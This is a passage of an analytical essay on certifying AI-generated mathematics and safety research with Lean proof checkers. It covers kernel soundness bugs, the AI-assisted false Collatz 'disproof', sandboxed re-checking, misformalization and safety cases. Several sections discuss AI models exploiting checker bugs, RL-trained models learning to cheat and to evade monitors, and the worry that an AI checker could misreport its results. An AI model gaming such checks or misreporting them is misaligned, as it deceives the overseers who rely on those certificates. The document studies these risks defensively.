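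Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, applies this objection to AI. He argues that nobody has the two things needed for strong guarantees about AI systems in the real world: a complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry and biology, and sufficiently accurate data about the AI system's starting situation. Engineers have known about such limits for decades, and Dickson finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification for AI safety have mostly dismissed them.

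Tegmark and Omohundro describe a DNA synthesizer that would need a proof of safety for each operation. A program can easily check that a requested sequence matches nothing on a list of known pathogens. But proving that an unfamiliar sequence is harmless would require rules for what it does inside a cell and what that does to a person, and biologists don't have a complete set. Those rules would have to come from experiments, so AI may become much better at finding proofs without supplying them.

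The problem with data applies less widely. A prover doesn't need exact starting conditions if the proof covers every starting point within a range. How well this works depends on how quickly errors grow. If a position is uncertain by 1 millimetre and the uncertainty doubles every second, then after 20 seconds the proof must allow for 2^20 millimetres, or just over a kilometre. In a system that dampens errors, such as a room with a thermostat, the uncertainty shrinks, so a proof can cover a long period. Dickson's argument is therefore strong against guarantees for unstable or poorly understood systems, but much weaker against guarantees for machines that engineers have designed to be predictable.

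### Sorting research by how easily people can check it

These arguments do not show that certificates are useless where the subject is abstract or well understood. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says he likes formal verification and wants it as part of a portfolio, although he thinks many papers on it claim far too much. Chip designers already combine methods in this way, proving smaller parts of a design correct and running randomized tests on the larger design.

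The philosopher Joe Carlsmith provides a way of deciding what belongs where. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is concerned with alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. He wants AI to do much of this work, but only if people can tell whether it has done it well. He distinguishes three kinds of work by how easily people can evaluate them:

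- In "number-go-up" tasks, a score measures success, for example how fast a program runs.
- Normal science requires people to design experiments and interpret the results. This is harder to evaluate than a score, but people have a good record of doing it. Carlsmith puts a lot of alignment research here.
- Conceptual research has few outside checks. People mostly evaluate it by thinking about it, which he considers a comparatively weak method. An example would be an argument about what a much more capable AI would want.

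Carlsmith is most optimistic about work that people can evaluate with experiments, formal methods or both. He hopes that AI systems can do a great deal of this work and that the results will help people automate conceptual research safely. In a comment on the essay, he adds that even experimental researchers have to think about which measurements best capture what they care about, but they can keep checking their ideas against results.

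Work that is easy to score does not automatically come with a certificate. An AI system can raise its score by cheating, as in reward hacking, and you can't detect this from the score alone. Some conceptual work, however, contains mathematics that a kernel could check. Carlsmith's categories show where people can evaluate results well, but someone still has to judge in each case whether a small program could evaluate them.

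Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about the work that remains for judgment. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that automated alignment research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. Much of the research consists of what they call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and which humans judge in systematically flawed ways. One such task is deciding what to measure. Researchers can't safely give an advanced AI system the chance to do serious harm, so they measure something else, such as honesty, and hope that it indicates how the system would behave. A certificate could confirm that a model answered 98% of the questions on a test honestly, but not that it will be honest when a lie would help it.

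The value of partial certification depends on whether the steps that can be certified are also the ones where researchers go wrong. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten steps, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If sound certificates remove the risk from five of them, it rises to 77%. But suppose one step is instead a judgment with a 50% chance of being wrong. Certifying the other nine raises the overall chance from 32% to 50%, which is the most that certificates of that kind can achieve.

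### Safety cases

Safety engineers have long combined different kinds of evidence in a single argument. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to the most capable AI systems, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, in *Safety Cases*, think such arguments can help demonstrate safety to decision-makers, but also list open questions about how to construct them.

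OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies the idea to an earlier stage. OpenAI proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity.

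The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of the proposed safeguards and notes that they cover only this kind of training, not deployment. The table uses some of them to illustrate how a simplified safety case could combine certificates with other evidence. The division between certificates and other evidence is not OpenAI's.

| Claim | Possible support | What remains uncertain |
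|---|---|---|
| The network rules leave the model no route to the internet | A proof about the rules | Whether the equipment enforces the rules |
| Nobody has altered the stored records of what AI agents did | Digital fingerprints that a program can recompute | Whether the records were complete to begin with |
| The monitoring system catches harmful actions | Measurements in staged attacks | Whether real attempts resemble the staged ones |
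| Training has not taught the model to cheat | Tests and inspection of the training data | Whether the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test |
| The safeguards are sufficient together | The judgment of reviewers | Whether the reviewers have overlooked something |

The judgment in the last row determines whether the run goes ahead, and no kernel can check it. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, reports that several senior managers should review each safety case and each should be able to veto the run. This resembles running a proof through several checkers, but the managers work for the same company and may share its assumptions and its interest in continuing. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and that models need a safety review before they advance to the next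 stage.

A supporter of fuller certification could object that a powerful AI system only has to find the weakest row of the table. This is a good objection, but its strength depends on whether anyone can replace that row with a proof. The mixed approach also risks the Titanic effect, because a manager who sees that the network rules passed a kernel's check may examine the rest of the argument less carefully.

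### Five questions that divide the views

People who want AI research to come with certificates, people who think certificates miss the point, and people who would certify only some parts disagree mainly about five questions:

1. How sound are real checkers? All three views allow that a small program is easier to trust than a large one. But a strong AI system might search for a soundness bug on purpose, and if it could usually find one, even the limited use of certificates would be in trouble.
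2. Can people make sure that a formal statement says what they meant? De Millo and colleagues and Smith both expect mistakes here that no proof can reveal. Supporters of certificates need a way to find most of them without reading the proof.
3. How much research code can anyone verify? Critics point to long specifications and constant changes. Their opponents expect AI to make new proofs cheap enough to keep up.
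4. What could a certificate for an experiment establish? It might show that a particular program produced a particular number, which is less than showing that the number measures what the researcher says it does.
5. How much of AI research do certificates cover, and does that share include the steps where serious mistakes occur? Someone who thinks that nearly all the risk lies in conceptual judgment can accept every certificate and still think that little has changed.

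## Whether a small checker holds up against AI

For years, people found very few bugs that threatened Lean's soundness. In 2026 they found several, often with the help of AI models, which had become very good at finding them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports a short spike of bugs in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants. AI models were also writing more and longer Lean proofs, and some people wondered whether a model asked for a hard proof might exploit a bug instead. Joachim Breitner, who helps develop Lean, has not yet seen an AI agent do this without being asked to.

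### Proofs of False

The standard way to demonstrate a soundness bug is to make a checker accept a proof of False, a statement that has no proof in a consistent logic. Every statement follows from False, so anyone with such a proof can get the checker to accept any theorem and its negation.

In March 2026, Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and tips from experts to search for proofs of False.

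| Checker | Proofs of False |
|---|---|
| Rocq | 7 |
| Lean's official kernel | 0 |
| nanoda, an independent Lean kernel written in Rust | 2 |
| Lean4Lean, a Lean checker written in Lean | 1 |

Lean's official kernel was not necessarily the safest of the four, despite its zero. Stérin cautioned that the tips were unequal, so the model may have had better directions for some checkers than for others. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, helped find a bug in the official kernel, and another was found later that month.

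That second bug came to light after Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture on 25 July, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean accepted the "disproof". Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug, and Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, reproduces much of the developers' account.

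The bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. An inductive type is nested if its values sit inside another container, as when each node of a family tree holds a list of smaller family trees. The kernel generates an auxiliary type, here a special "list of family trees", and defines the two types together. Containers take parameters, such as the type of the items in a list. If a container had a parameter that its stored data didn't use, the auxiliary type omitted it, and the kernel never checked the argument the user had supplied for it. An argument of the wrong type could then lead to a proof of False.

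A user could reach the bug only by writing a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel, because Lean's front end, which processes ordinary source files, checks the argument and would have rejected it. The de Bruijn criterion relies on the kernel to catch mistakes that untrusted software lets through, but here the kernel missed a mistake that the untrusted front end would have caught. The developers call it an implementation bug and say that Lean's underlying theory does not have this flaw.

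### Two kernels with different flaws

The Collatz proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda. nanoda checked the argument that Lean's kernel skipped, but this version had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted one component from a structured value, nanoda did not verify the name of the type that the value was supposed to have. Kumar's proof put an expression with a wrong type name in the argument that Lean's kernel did not check. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda had a fix a week before anyone reported the Lean bug, so people with a current copy of nanoda were protected.

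In March, de Moura had claimed that an exploit would need the same bug in every kernel. The Collatz proof shows that this is wrong, because one bug in each kernel is enough and the bugs can be unrelated. Suppose each of two kernels has an exploitable flaw with probability 0.1, independently of the other. The probability that both have one is

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

A false proof can fool both kernels by exploiting a different flaw in each. Both flaws have to fit into a single proof, as they did in July, so the real risk is somewhat below 0.01. The second kernel is still worth running because it cuts the risk to a tenth or less of what it would be with one kernel. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* correctly gives the usual reason for a second kernel, that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another, but this covers only the case where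 the same bug fools both.

Copied code makes kernels more likely to fail together. Lean4Lean inherited the July bug because its author translated the official kernel's code for inductive types into another language. Suppose half of each kernel's 0.1 risk comes from a part that one kernel copied from the other. A flaw in that part makes both kernels fail, so the probability that both fail is at least 0.05, five times the 0.01 for independent kernels. Adding more kernels with the same copied part can't bring the probability that they all fail below 0.05.

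Kernels with no code in common can still fail together if one attacker is good enough to break them all. Kumar believes that the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence, although he can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested that both surfaced in the same month because models strong enough to find them had just become available. If he is right, the failures are not independent. Suppose there is an even chance that attackers have such a model, that it can break any given kernel with probability 0.2, and that weaker models never succeed. Each kernel still fails with probability 0.1, but five kernels all fail with probability

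0.5 × 0.2^5 = 0.00016

This is sixteen times the 0.00001 that five truly independent kernels would give, but it is still very small, which is the main argument for having many kernels.

Lean's developers have encouraged people to write more checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena, a collection of checkers for Lean proofs, had 36 entries in early December 2026, according to Breitner. How much protection they offer depends on how many people keep their copies up to date and how many of the checkers were written from scratch, since 36 translations of the same program would be little better than one.

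### Keeping the proof from running code

An attacker doesn't need a flaw in the kernel if they can tamper with the computer it runs on. Lean lets users extend the language, so a source file can change what the word "theorem" means in the lines that follow. The file can also run arbitrary programs while Lean compiles it, including programs that write to the disk. A malicious file could therefore tamper with the copy of Lean that is supposed to check it. Lean's compiled files are also risky because they contain code that the computer may execute.

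The defence is to export the proof to a plain data file that lists the definitions, statements and proof terms and contains no executable code. A checker reads this file without loading any of the author's code. The proof still has to be compiled, so that happens in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which only the exported file leaves.

Comparator automates the procedure. Lean's website dates its launch to June 2026 and describes it as a sandboxed judge that exports proofs and checks them again independently. It works with two inputs. The "challenge" is a short trusted file that states the theorem and leaves the proof blank, and the "solution" is the untrusted submission. Comparator then takes these steps:

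1. It builds the solution in the sandbox and exports it.
2. It compares the theorem in the solution with the one in the challenge, including the definitions that the theorem depends on.
3. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
4. It runs one or more kernels on the export.

The second step matters because two theorems can look the same and mean different things. Suppose a submission redefined the Riemann zeta function as the function that always equals 1. This function has no zeros, so any claim about where they lie would be trivially true, and every kernel would correctly accept the proof. Comparator would detect that the definition differs from the one in the challenge. It can't detect whether the challenge itself is misformalized, so people have to rule that out by other means.

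### Simpler kernels and verified ones

One way to make the kernel itself more reliable is to have it do less. Paulson favours a simpler kernel because it leaves fewer places for mistakes, and the July bug supports his view, since it was in one of the most complicated parts of Lean's kernel. Lean's developers have moved some way in this direction. They have revised Lean's logic to make checkers easier to write, and Breitner has written a tool that reconstructs any inductive type from five basic ones and supplies ordinary Lean proofs that the reconstructed type follows the right rules. A checker that works on the tool's output would not need special code for nested types, and a mistake in the tool should lead to a proof that the checker rejects.

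The other way is to prove that the checker is sound. Breitner considers this the real fix because it would rule out implementation bugs and address any suspicion that Lean's logic is inconsistent.

Mario Carneiro has been working on such a proof for Lean4Lean for several years. In the summer of 2026, the part about Lean's underlying theory was unfinished. By December, Breitner had heard rumours that AI had completed it, but nobody had published the result. The partial proof has not protected Lean4Lean from every bug. Stérin's search found a proof of False in Lean4Lean in March, and the bug copied from the official kernel affected it in July.

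Candle, which Kumar co-wrote, is further along. It is a verified version of HOL Light, an LCF-style proof assistant with a much simpler logic than Lean's, and its soundness proof extends down to the machine code. Kumar's company uses Candle, so his fake disproof also advertised verified checkers. But Candle can't check Lean proofs directly, because the two systems use different logics.

Breitner did not want to wait for Lean4Lean. On 30 July, he asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify each of its own steps in set theory. The idea is to read every Lean expression e as a set, written [e]. The checker then has two obligations:

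- When it simplifies e to e′, it must show that [e] = [e′].
- When it decides that e has type t, it must show that [e] ∈ [t], meaning that the first set is a member of the second.

A statement with no proofs corresponds to a set with no members, so False becomes the empty set. If the checker accepted a proof p of False, then [p] would have to be a member of the empty set, which is impossible.

After a few weeks this program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics, but it was too slow for practical use. It had to keep a second, set-theoretic version of everything it did and work out many types again to complete the justifications. For example, before replacing x with a in a function's definition, it had to confirm that a was a valid input. Breitner called this extra work a "certification tax" and gave up on the program.

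It was what McConnell and colleagues call a certifying algorithm, because it justified each answer separately. The alternative is to prove once that the program can never go wrong and then let it run at full speed. Two newer checkers, con-ron and Breitner's con-leche, have proofs of this kind. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), these proofs show, "relative to set theory", that neither checker can accept a false proof.

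Any proof that a Lean checker is sound must assume something that Lean's logic does not provide. Proving that the checker never accepts a proof of False would also prove that the logic is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency. Set theory is a reasonable assumption, because most of mathematics already relies on it.

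The other assumptions are more mundane:

- Some other checker has to accept the soundness proof, and that checker could have a bug. An error here would have to coincide with a real flaw in the verified program to do any harm.
- The soundness theorem must say the right thing. If it describes Lean's rules incorrectly, or leaves out the code that reads the export file, the program can be wrong in ways that the theorem doesn't mention.
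- The rest of the trusted base must still work. con-leche, for example, is built with Lean, whose runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program uses, had a bug of its own that came to light through a verified compression program called lean-zip.

Verification therefore leaves risks that are much harder for an attacker to exploit. Someone submitting a false proof controls only the contents of the export file, and would have to use them to trigger a fault in the compiler or runtime, or to find a contradiction in set theory.

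### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis in a day

These defences had their first major test on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that the zeros of the zeta function all lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. A proof would show how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution. Alpöge published a four-page note sketching the ideas, but no conventional proof. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that he instead released 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines, some 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments.

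Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* lists four questions that Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the announcement, to ask about any proof "verified in Lean": whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. Because of the timing, nobody could suspect that he had chosen the questions to suit this proof.

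Alpöge did not write the statement himself. He used the definition in Mathlib, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described the year before. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number s,

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then Re(s) = 1/2

The zeta function's well-understood zeros are the negative even numbers, and 1 is the only point where the function has no finite value. Different people wrote the statement for other purposes before the proof existed, which is the kind of independence De Millo and colleagues asked for.

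In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), logged the checks as they finished. He had compiled all the files without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the announcement. He confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files were identical, byte for byte, to the official ones, and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The exported proof, which the kernels then began checking, was 61.6 gigabytes, or 7.7 when compressed. The compressed file was nearly eighty times the size of Flyspeck's.

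| Checker | What it examined | State at 22:05 UTC on 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | The compiled files, one by one | Accepted all 175,187 at about 18:17 |
| nanoda | The export | Accepted at 19:05, after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| con-leche | The export | Accepted at 21:19, after 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| Lean4Lean | The compiled files, one by one | Accepted all 175,187 at about 21:55 |
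| Lean's official kernel, in its default and "paranoid" versions | The export | Still running |

Lean4Lean initially stopped on five files that exceeded its default limit on computing steps, but it accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The older copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not check the proof because they did not support one of its inductive types. Neither problem counts against the proof, because these programs failed to finish checking it and did not find an error.

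To check the theorem against Mathlib's statement, volunteers wrote a challenge file that imported only Mathlib and stated five theorems without proofs: the Riemann hypothesis and four others, including a generalized version for related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Two separately written tools, Comparator and a mode of con-leche, compared the challenge with Alpöge's solution. Con-leche went through the challenge's 51,692 definitions and theorems and reported that the solution justified all five statements.

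On the afternoon of 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof as correct and declared "full confidence" in them. By then, dozens of people had compiled the files and obtained the same export.

The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had examined the export, but Maier reports that neither version of the kernel had accepted or rejected it by the morning of 22 November. The communities may have meant someone else's run, or the earlier run on the compiled files. The difference matters a little, because malicious code in the sources can affect the compiled files but not the export. Still, a result from the official kernel would have added very little, because nanoda and con-leche had accepted the export and a second build inside a sandbox had reproduced it exactly. By Maier's account, Lean4Lean and con-ron had also accepted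 it.

Parts of the proof use tactics that skip Lean's front-end checks, which is also how the Collatz proof reached the kernel's bug. This is legitimate because the kernel is supposed to be sufficient without those checks, but it makes the separate kernels more important. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, which is based on the same family of models that produced the proof. Because a sceptic might worry that it misreported the results, he published the export and digital fingerprints of the files, so that anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory and a fast machine can repeat the con-leche run in minutes. In this case people did the independent checking that the de Bruijn criterion requires, although in Bauer's experience nobody bothers.

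A false proof would have to exploit one flaw in Lean's kernel and another in nanoda, and also pass a checker that has a soundness proof. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything fishy was "approximately zero", which seems right about the logic.

Nobody has read the proof. People read the definitions behind its statement but left the 17 million lines to machines. Alpöge has not mastered large parts of the argument. His note mentioned a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, and commentators believed the figure until he said it was a joke and apologized, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the proof. In December the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not decided whether to pay. Its president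 said that any award would have to wait until formal verification was complete, and that the rules predate AI.

Mathematicians nevertheless believed the proof within a day, because they trusted the checkers and one short definition. The social process that De Millo and colleagues considered essential to belief began only afterwards. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes Sutherland as saying that understanding the mathematics will take much work and that he can't wait to begin. Number theorists who want to use the new ideas elsewhere will need to do that work, but anyone who only needs the result to be true can skip it.

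### A bet on undetected false proofs

A checker that has survived this test may still fail against an AI system that sets out to deceive it. Two specialists have bet $256 on whether that will happen, with the winnings going to charity. One has worked for about eight years on formal methods and also works in cybersecurity. The other writes and reviews programs that extend Lean. The cybersecurity specialist wins if all of the following happen within a year of the bet:

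- Someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it, for example because it claims a significant result.
- The proof is flawed, either because it exploits a bug in Lean or because its statement is subtly wrong.
- It takes at least 48 hours for anyone to discover this.

The Collatz proof would not have qualified, because anyone who reviewed it could see that it was cheating.

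Both expect people to find more soundness bugs and AI systems to exploit some of them. The cybersecurity specialist's reason is how companies train their models. Lean clearly accepts or rejects every proof, which makes it attractive for reinforcement learning, and models trained this way regularly learn to cheat. A model that is rewarded whenever the kernel accepts its proof is also rewarded when the kernel wrongly accepts an invalid one. If its developers add a monitor to catch this, training may teach the model to evade the monitor too. The flaw could then go unnoticed in a library of a hundred million lines.

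The Lean programmer thinks people would catch the cheat in time. A false proof has to pass through the export file, which experts can load into a fresh copy of Lean and inspect however they like, and some other test tends to expose a trick that fools a kernel. For instance, Lean reports an error at once when someone writes the faulty definition from the Collatz proof back out as ordinary source code, and programs can run that test on every definition in a library. A text search will also often find the commands an attacker needs to bypass Lean's normal checks, because they are distinctive. The programmer admits that he has thought less about false statements than about false proofs.

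His argument is persuasive for tricks that resemble known ones, but weaker for a flaw in a part of the system that nobody has thought to probe. The 48 hours may also be too generous to the reviewers. The communities certified the Riemann proof well within that time, and if it had contained the kind of flaw the cybersecurity specialist has in mind, they would have vouched for it before anyone found out.

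The cybersecurity specialist wins the bet if a single flawed proof lasts 48 hours, but a flaw in the statement being proved would not be evidence against the checkers. The specialist loses if a year passes without such a proof. That result would be weaker evidence than it sounds, because the bet relies on someone eventually noticing the flaw, and a false proof that fooled everyone permanently would look the same as a true one.

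An experiment could estimate how often people notice a false proof after every kernel has accepted it. Researchers could take a set of very large AI-written proofs and make some of them false by exploiting the July bug, or another that Lean's developers have since fixed. They could then give the whole set to reviewers who have only the old kernels and don't know which proofs are false, and measure the share of false proofs the reviewers catch within two days.

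## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. In the notation of the first section, check(s, r, c) takes the claim s as given, so a checker can be sound and still accept a correct proof of the wrong s.

### How a true theorem can mislead

In Lean, the natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and subtracting one natural number from another has to give a natural number. Lean therefore returns 0 when the real answer would be negative, so 2 − 3 = 0. Suppose someone wants to prove that a business plan never loses money, declares revenue and cost as natural numbers, and writes

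revenue − cost ≥ 0

Lean accepts a one-line proof of this for every revenue and cost, because no natural number is less than 0. If the author had declared the two quantities as integers, the same formula would be false for a revenue of 2 and a cost of 3. A reader who sees only the formula can't tell whether the quantities are natural numbers or integers.

Default values cause the same trouble in more advanced mathematics. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) imagine a text that defines n as the least natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. The text then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and claims that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution, so r is undefined. But Lean's function for finding the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 for the empty set. Lean therefore takes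 n to be 0 and r to be 1, and accepts the claim.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can determine, for every definition of this kind, whether the object it describes exists, even if the program could solve the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops). They conclude that faithful translation into Lean is harder than any computational problem. The result rules out a perfect translator, but it is little guide to how often a translator goes wrong on ordinary texts, which seldom define objects whose existence nobody can settle. Proof search has a similar limit in principle, and AI systems still find many proofs.

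Someone can also change what the symbols mean. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives a two-line example. One line makes the plus sign mean multiplication of natural numbers, and the other states and proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The file compiles, and a tool that rechecks compiled proofs with the kernel accepts it. The list of axioms contains nothing unusual, and Lean displays the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel accepted a true statement, 1 × 0 = 0, so, as Rute points out, this is not a soundness bug.

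### The Navier–Stokes statement

Lean's checkers accepted OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, so the dispute is about what the proof is a proof of. The equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f and ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity and f is an outside force, such as gravity or a propeller. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers its prize for a proof of any one of four statements. In simplified form, they are:

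- (A) With no outside force, every smooth initial flow in infinite space stays smooth forever.
- (B) The same holds for flows that repeat periodically in space.
- (C) For some smooth initial flow in infinite space and some smooth force, no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever.
- (D) Smooth solutions can also fail in this way for periodic flows.

OpenAI claims to prove (C) and derives (D) from it. It states that for every positive viscosity, some smooth force drives a fluid from rest to unbounded speed by time 1 while the fluid's energy stays finite. According to OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, which holds the Lean files, the formal theorems are also (C) and (D).

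The force makes the result controversial, because (C) is not the opposite of (A). Refuting (A) would require a flow that breaks down without any force, but OpenAI's fluid starts at rest and would stay at rest if nothing pushed it. (A) and (C) could therefore both be true. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that the proof seems eligible for the prize, but only through a "controversial loophole". OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the money. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* takes this as a sign that the company doubts its claim, but the sign is weak, because one OpenAI researcher estimated that the computation alone cost several million dollars.

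There are good reasons to count the problem as solved. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description, says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". OpenAI's proof builds on the methods of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had also worked on versions with a force. They had found flows that break down, but the forces they needed were not smooth, and OpenAI's proof closes that gap.

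On this evidence, OpenAI formalized the official problem correctly. If there was a mistake, it was in the official text, which has allowed a force since 2000. Checking the Lean statement against that text can't reveal such a mistake, and only people who know why the question matters can decide whether allowing a force was a mistake.

### A checked theorem and an unchecked paper

OpenAI also published its proof as an ordinary paper, and Bastounis and colleagues complain that the paper and the Lean code do not match. In one of their two examples, the paper bounds the first m derivatives of one function using the first m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. In the other, both the bound and the argument for it differ.

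They accept that Lean shows the main theorem is correct, and don't claim the paper is wrong. But no kernel has checked the paper's version of these bounds. A mathematician who wants to use one of them elsewhere has to verify it by hand, as with any other paper.

Their simplest example shows how a mismatch can hide an error. Someone claims that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1, and argues that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)². The factorization is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1, while p(0) is 1. When Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). An AI system that keeps revising until Lean accepts something has every reason to replace a bad argument with a good one. Lean's approval then covers the theorem but not the argument that the person wrote.

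On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of AI-written manuscripts, many of them with Lean formalizations. *ProofStudio* (Nagashima, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts after a sign error invalidated one argument and two proofs that depended on it. It doesn't say whether the three had Lean proofs, but they probably did not have complete ones, because a kernel would have rejected the faulty step. If a Lean proof had reached the same theorem by another route, OpenAI could have corrected the manuscript instead of withdrawing it. *ProofStudio* also treats the sign error as a mistake in reasoning and discusses wrong formal statements as a separate problem. The withdrawals are therefore better evidence for using kernels than for doubting formal statements.

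### An audit of ten results

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined the reviews of ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August. An internal OpenAI model found the proofs, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalized the results in Lean. The public files list complete formal proofs for all ten.

The audit covers 18 reports, one to three on each result. Reviewers were asked to state what they had checked, any conflicts of interest, how they had used AI, and what they were still unsure of. Sienicki and Sienicki then distinguished between confirmed errors, gaps in a proof, omissions that a reader could fill in, and steps that nobody had checked deeply enough to judge.

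No confirmed errors remained in the main results. The biggest reservation concerns a proof about Ehrhart's volume conjecture, a problem in geometry. One reviewer asked for minor revisions, while another found the analysis too compressed to verify and asked for major ones.

One objection was the reviewers' own mistake. A proof about quantum games included a condition on the probability of losing, which the manuscript wrote as W with a bar over it. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the condition seemed to be about the probability of winning. The reviewers' objection was plausible for the altered formula, and they withdrew it after looking at the typeset page. An AI system working from the extracted text could easily misformalize the condition in the same way.

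Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish the proposition in Lean, the theorem in the manuscript, and the achievement claimed in the announcement. This distinction is useful for the result on Connes's rigidity conjecture, which is about algebras built from groups. OpenAI's formal theorem states that there is an infinite family of counterexamples. A separate paper by S. Zhou, written with AI assistance, gives only one counterexample pair. If Zhou is right, the conjecture is false even if OpenAI's proof is wrong, but the existence of the infinite family still depends on that proof.

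The audit is weak evidence about misformalization. Its authors organized the reviews and wrote some of them, so they are not independent. Some reports compared the Lean statements with the published theorems, but the audit doesn't say how many of the ten statements anyone compared. Even ten perfect comparisons with no mismatch would leave a lot of uncertainty. If a quarter of all such statements were wrong, a set of ten would contain no wrong ones with probability

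0.75^10 ≈ 0.06

### Rates for automatic formalization

The audit looked at a few prominent results, but misformalization seems to be much more common when AI systems translate whole books. In spring 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 definitions and theorems in about 500,000 lines. Bastounis and colleagues quote several replies from Lean users. In its paper, Meta counted 56% of one book's target statements as formalized. Jack McCarthy went through them and could not find one without a fatal error, so he put the correct figure at 0%. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry book, about 60% of which Meta had counted as done, and found that the completed parts seemed to be exactly those already in Mathlib.

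Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful. The gap between 56% and 0% suggests that those systems missed errors an experienced user could see. But McCarthy's figure is one person's count for one book, made in an online discussion, so it can't serve as a general error rate. To estimate one, researchers would need several reviewers to judge a random sample of statements independently.

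Even a low rate of wrong definitions would matter in a large library, because later theorems rely on earlier definitions. If 2% of definitions are wrong and the errors are independent, a theorem that uses 50 of them has only a 36% chance of using no wrong ones. But people who use a definition often notice when it is wrong, so the rate should fall as a library ages.

### Ways to check a statement

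Mathematicians have several ways to check a formal statement without reading the proof. Suppose someone formalizes Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and defines a prime as a natural number whose only divisors are 1 and itself. This definition wrongly includes 1, so the formal conjecture is slightly weaker than the real one.

| Method | How it can reveal this error | What it can miss |
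|---|---|---|
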